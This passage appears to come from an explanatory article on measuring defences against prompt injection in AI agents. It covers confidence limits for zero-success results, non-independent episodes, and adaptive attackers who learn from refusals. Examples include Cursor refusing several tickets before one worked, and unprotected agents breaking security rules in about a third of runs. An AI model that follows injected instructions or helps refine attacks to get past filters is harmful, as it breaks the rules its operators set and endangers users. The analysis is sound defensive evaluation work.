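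*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1320) ≈ 0.0023

The result would then be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.23%, or one attack in 440.

But the episodes weren't independent, because they came from running 44 tasks 30 times each, with five runs for each combination of three models and two kinds of prompt. If every task gave the same result on all 30 runs, there would be only 44 independent observations, and the upper limit would rise to about 6.6%. The right figure for these tasks is probably between the two limits. Neither limit is much of a guide to another company's tasks, because Kravchenko and colleagues didn't draw the 44 at random from real business work.

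The zero is evidence for APPA because the attacks worked on unprotected agents, unlike AgentDojo's attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna. In the comparison runs without APPA's policies, agents broke a security rule in 432 of 1,320 matching episodes, or about a third. The other two thirds provide less evidence for APPA, since agents did nothing forbidden in them even without protection.

The formula doesn't work against an attacker who adapts. It is valid only if the next attack comes from the same collection as the previous ones and has the same chance of success. A real attacker can discard whatever failed and use what the failures revealed to choose the next attempt. Zenity's researcher saw Cursor refuse several tickets before one worked. Someone who had stopped counting after the refusals would have reported no successful attacks, and the formula would have given a reassuring limit that didn't apply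 to the next ticket.

This objection is most damaging to filters, because their protection depends on how a model responds to particular wording. The Sanitizer also had a perfect score until Bhagwatkar and colleagues adapted their attacks to it. CapLite's guarantee holds whatever instructions its model follows, so Xu and colleagues could test it by checking logs for actions that broke the design's two rules. They found none in 25,452 episodes. That is good evidence that the code works as they describe, and more persuasive attack wording wouldn't weaken that evidence.

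An adaptive attacker could still look for mistakes in the code, labels or policies, or use an exit that the guarantee doesn't cover. Xu and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in which Praneeth Narisetty and others argue that researchers haven't tested defences outside the model against adaptive attackers. Xu and colleagues ran their own attacks on CapLite's rules, but only in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. In a real product, the attacker could also exploit the software that copies the text beforehand and the software that displays the answer.
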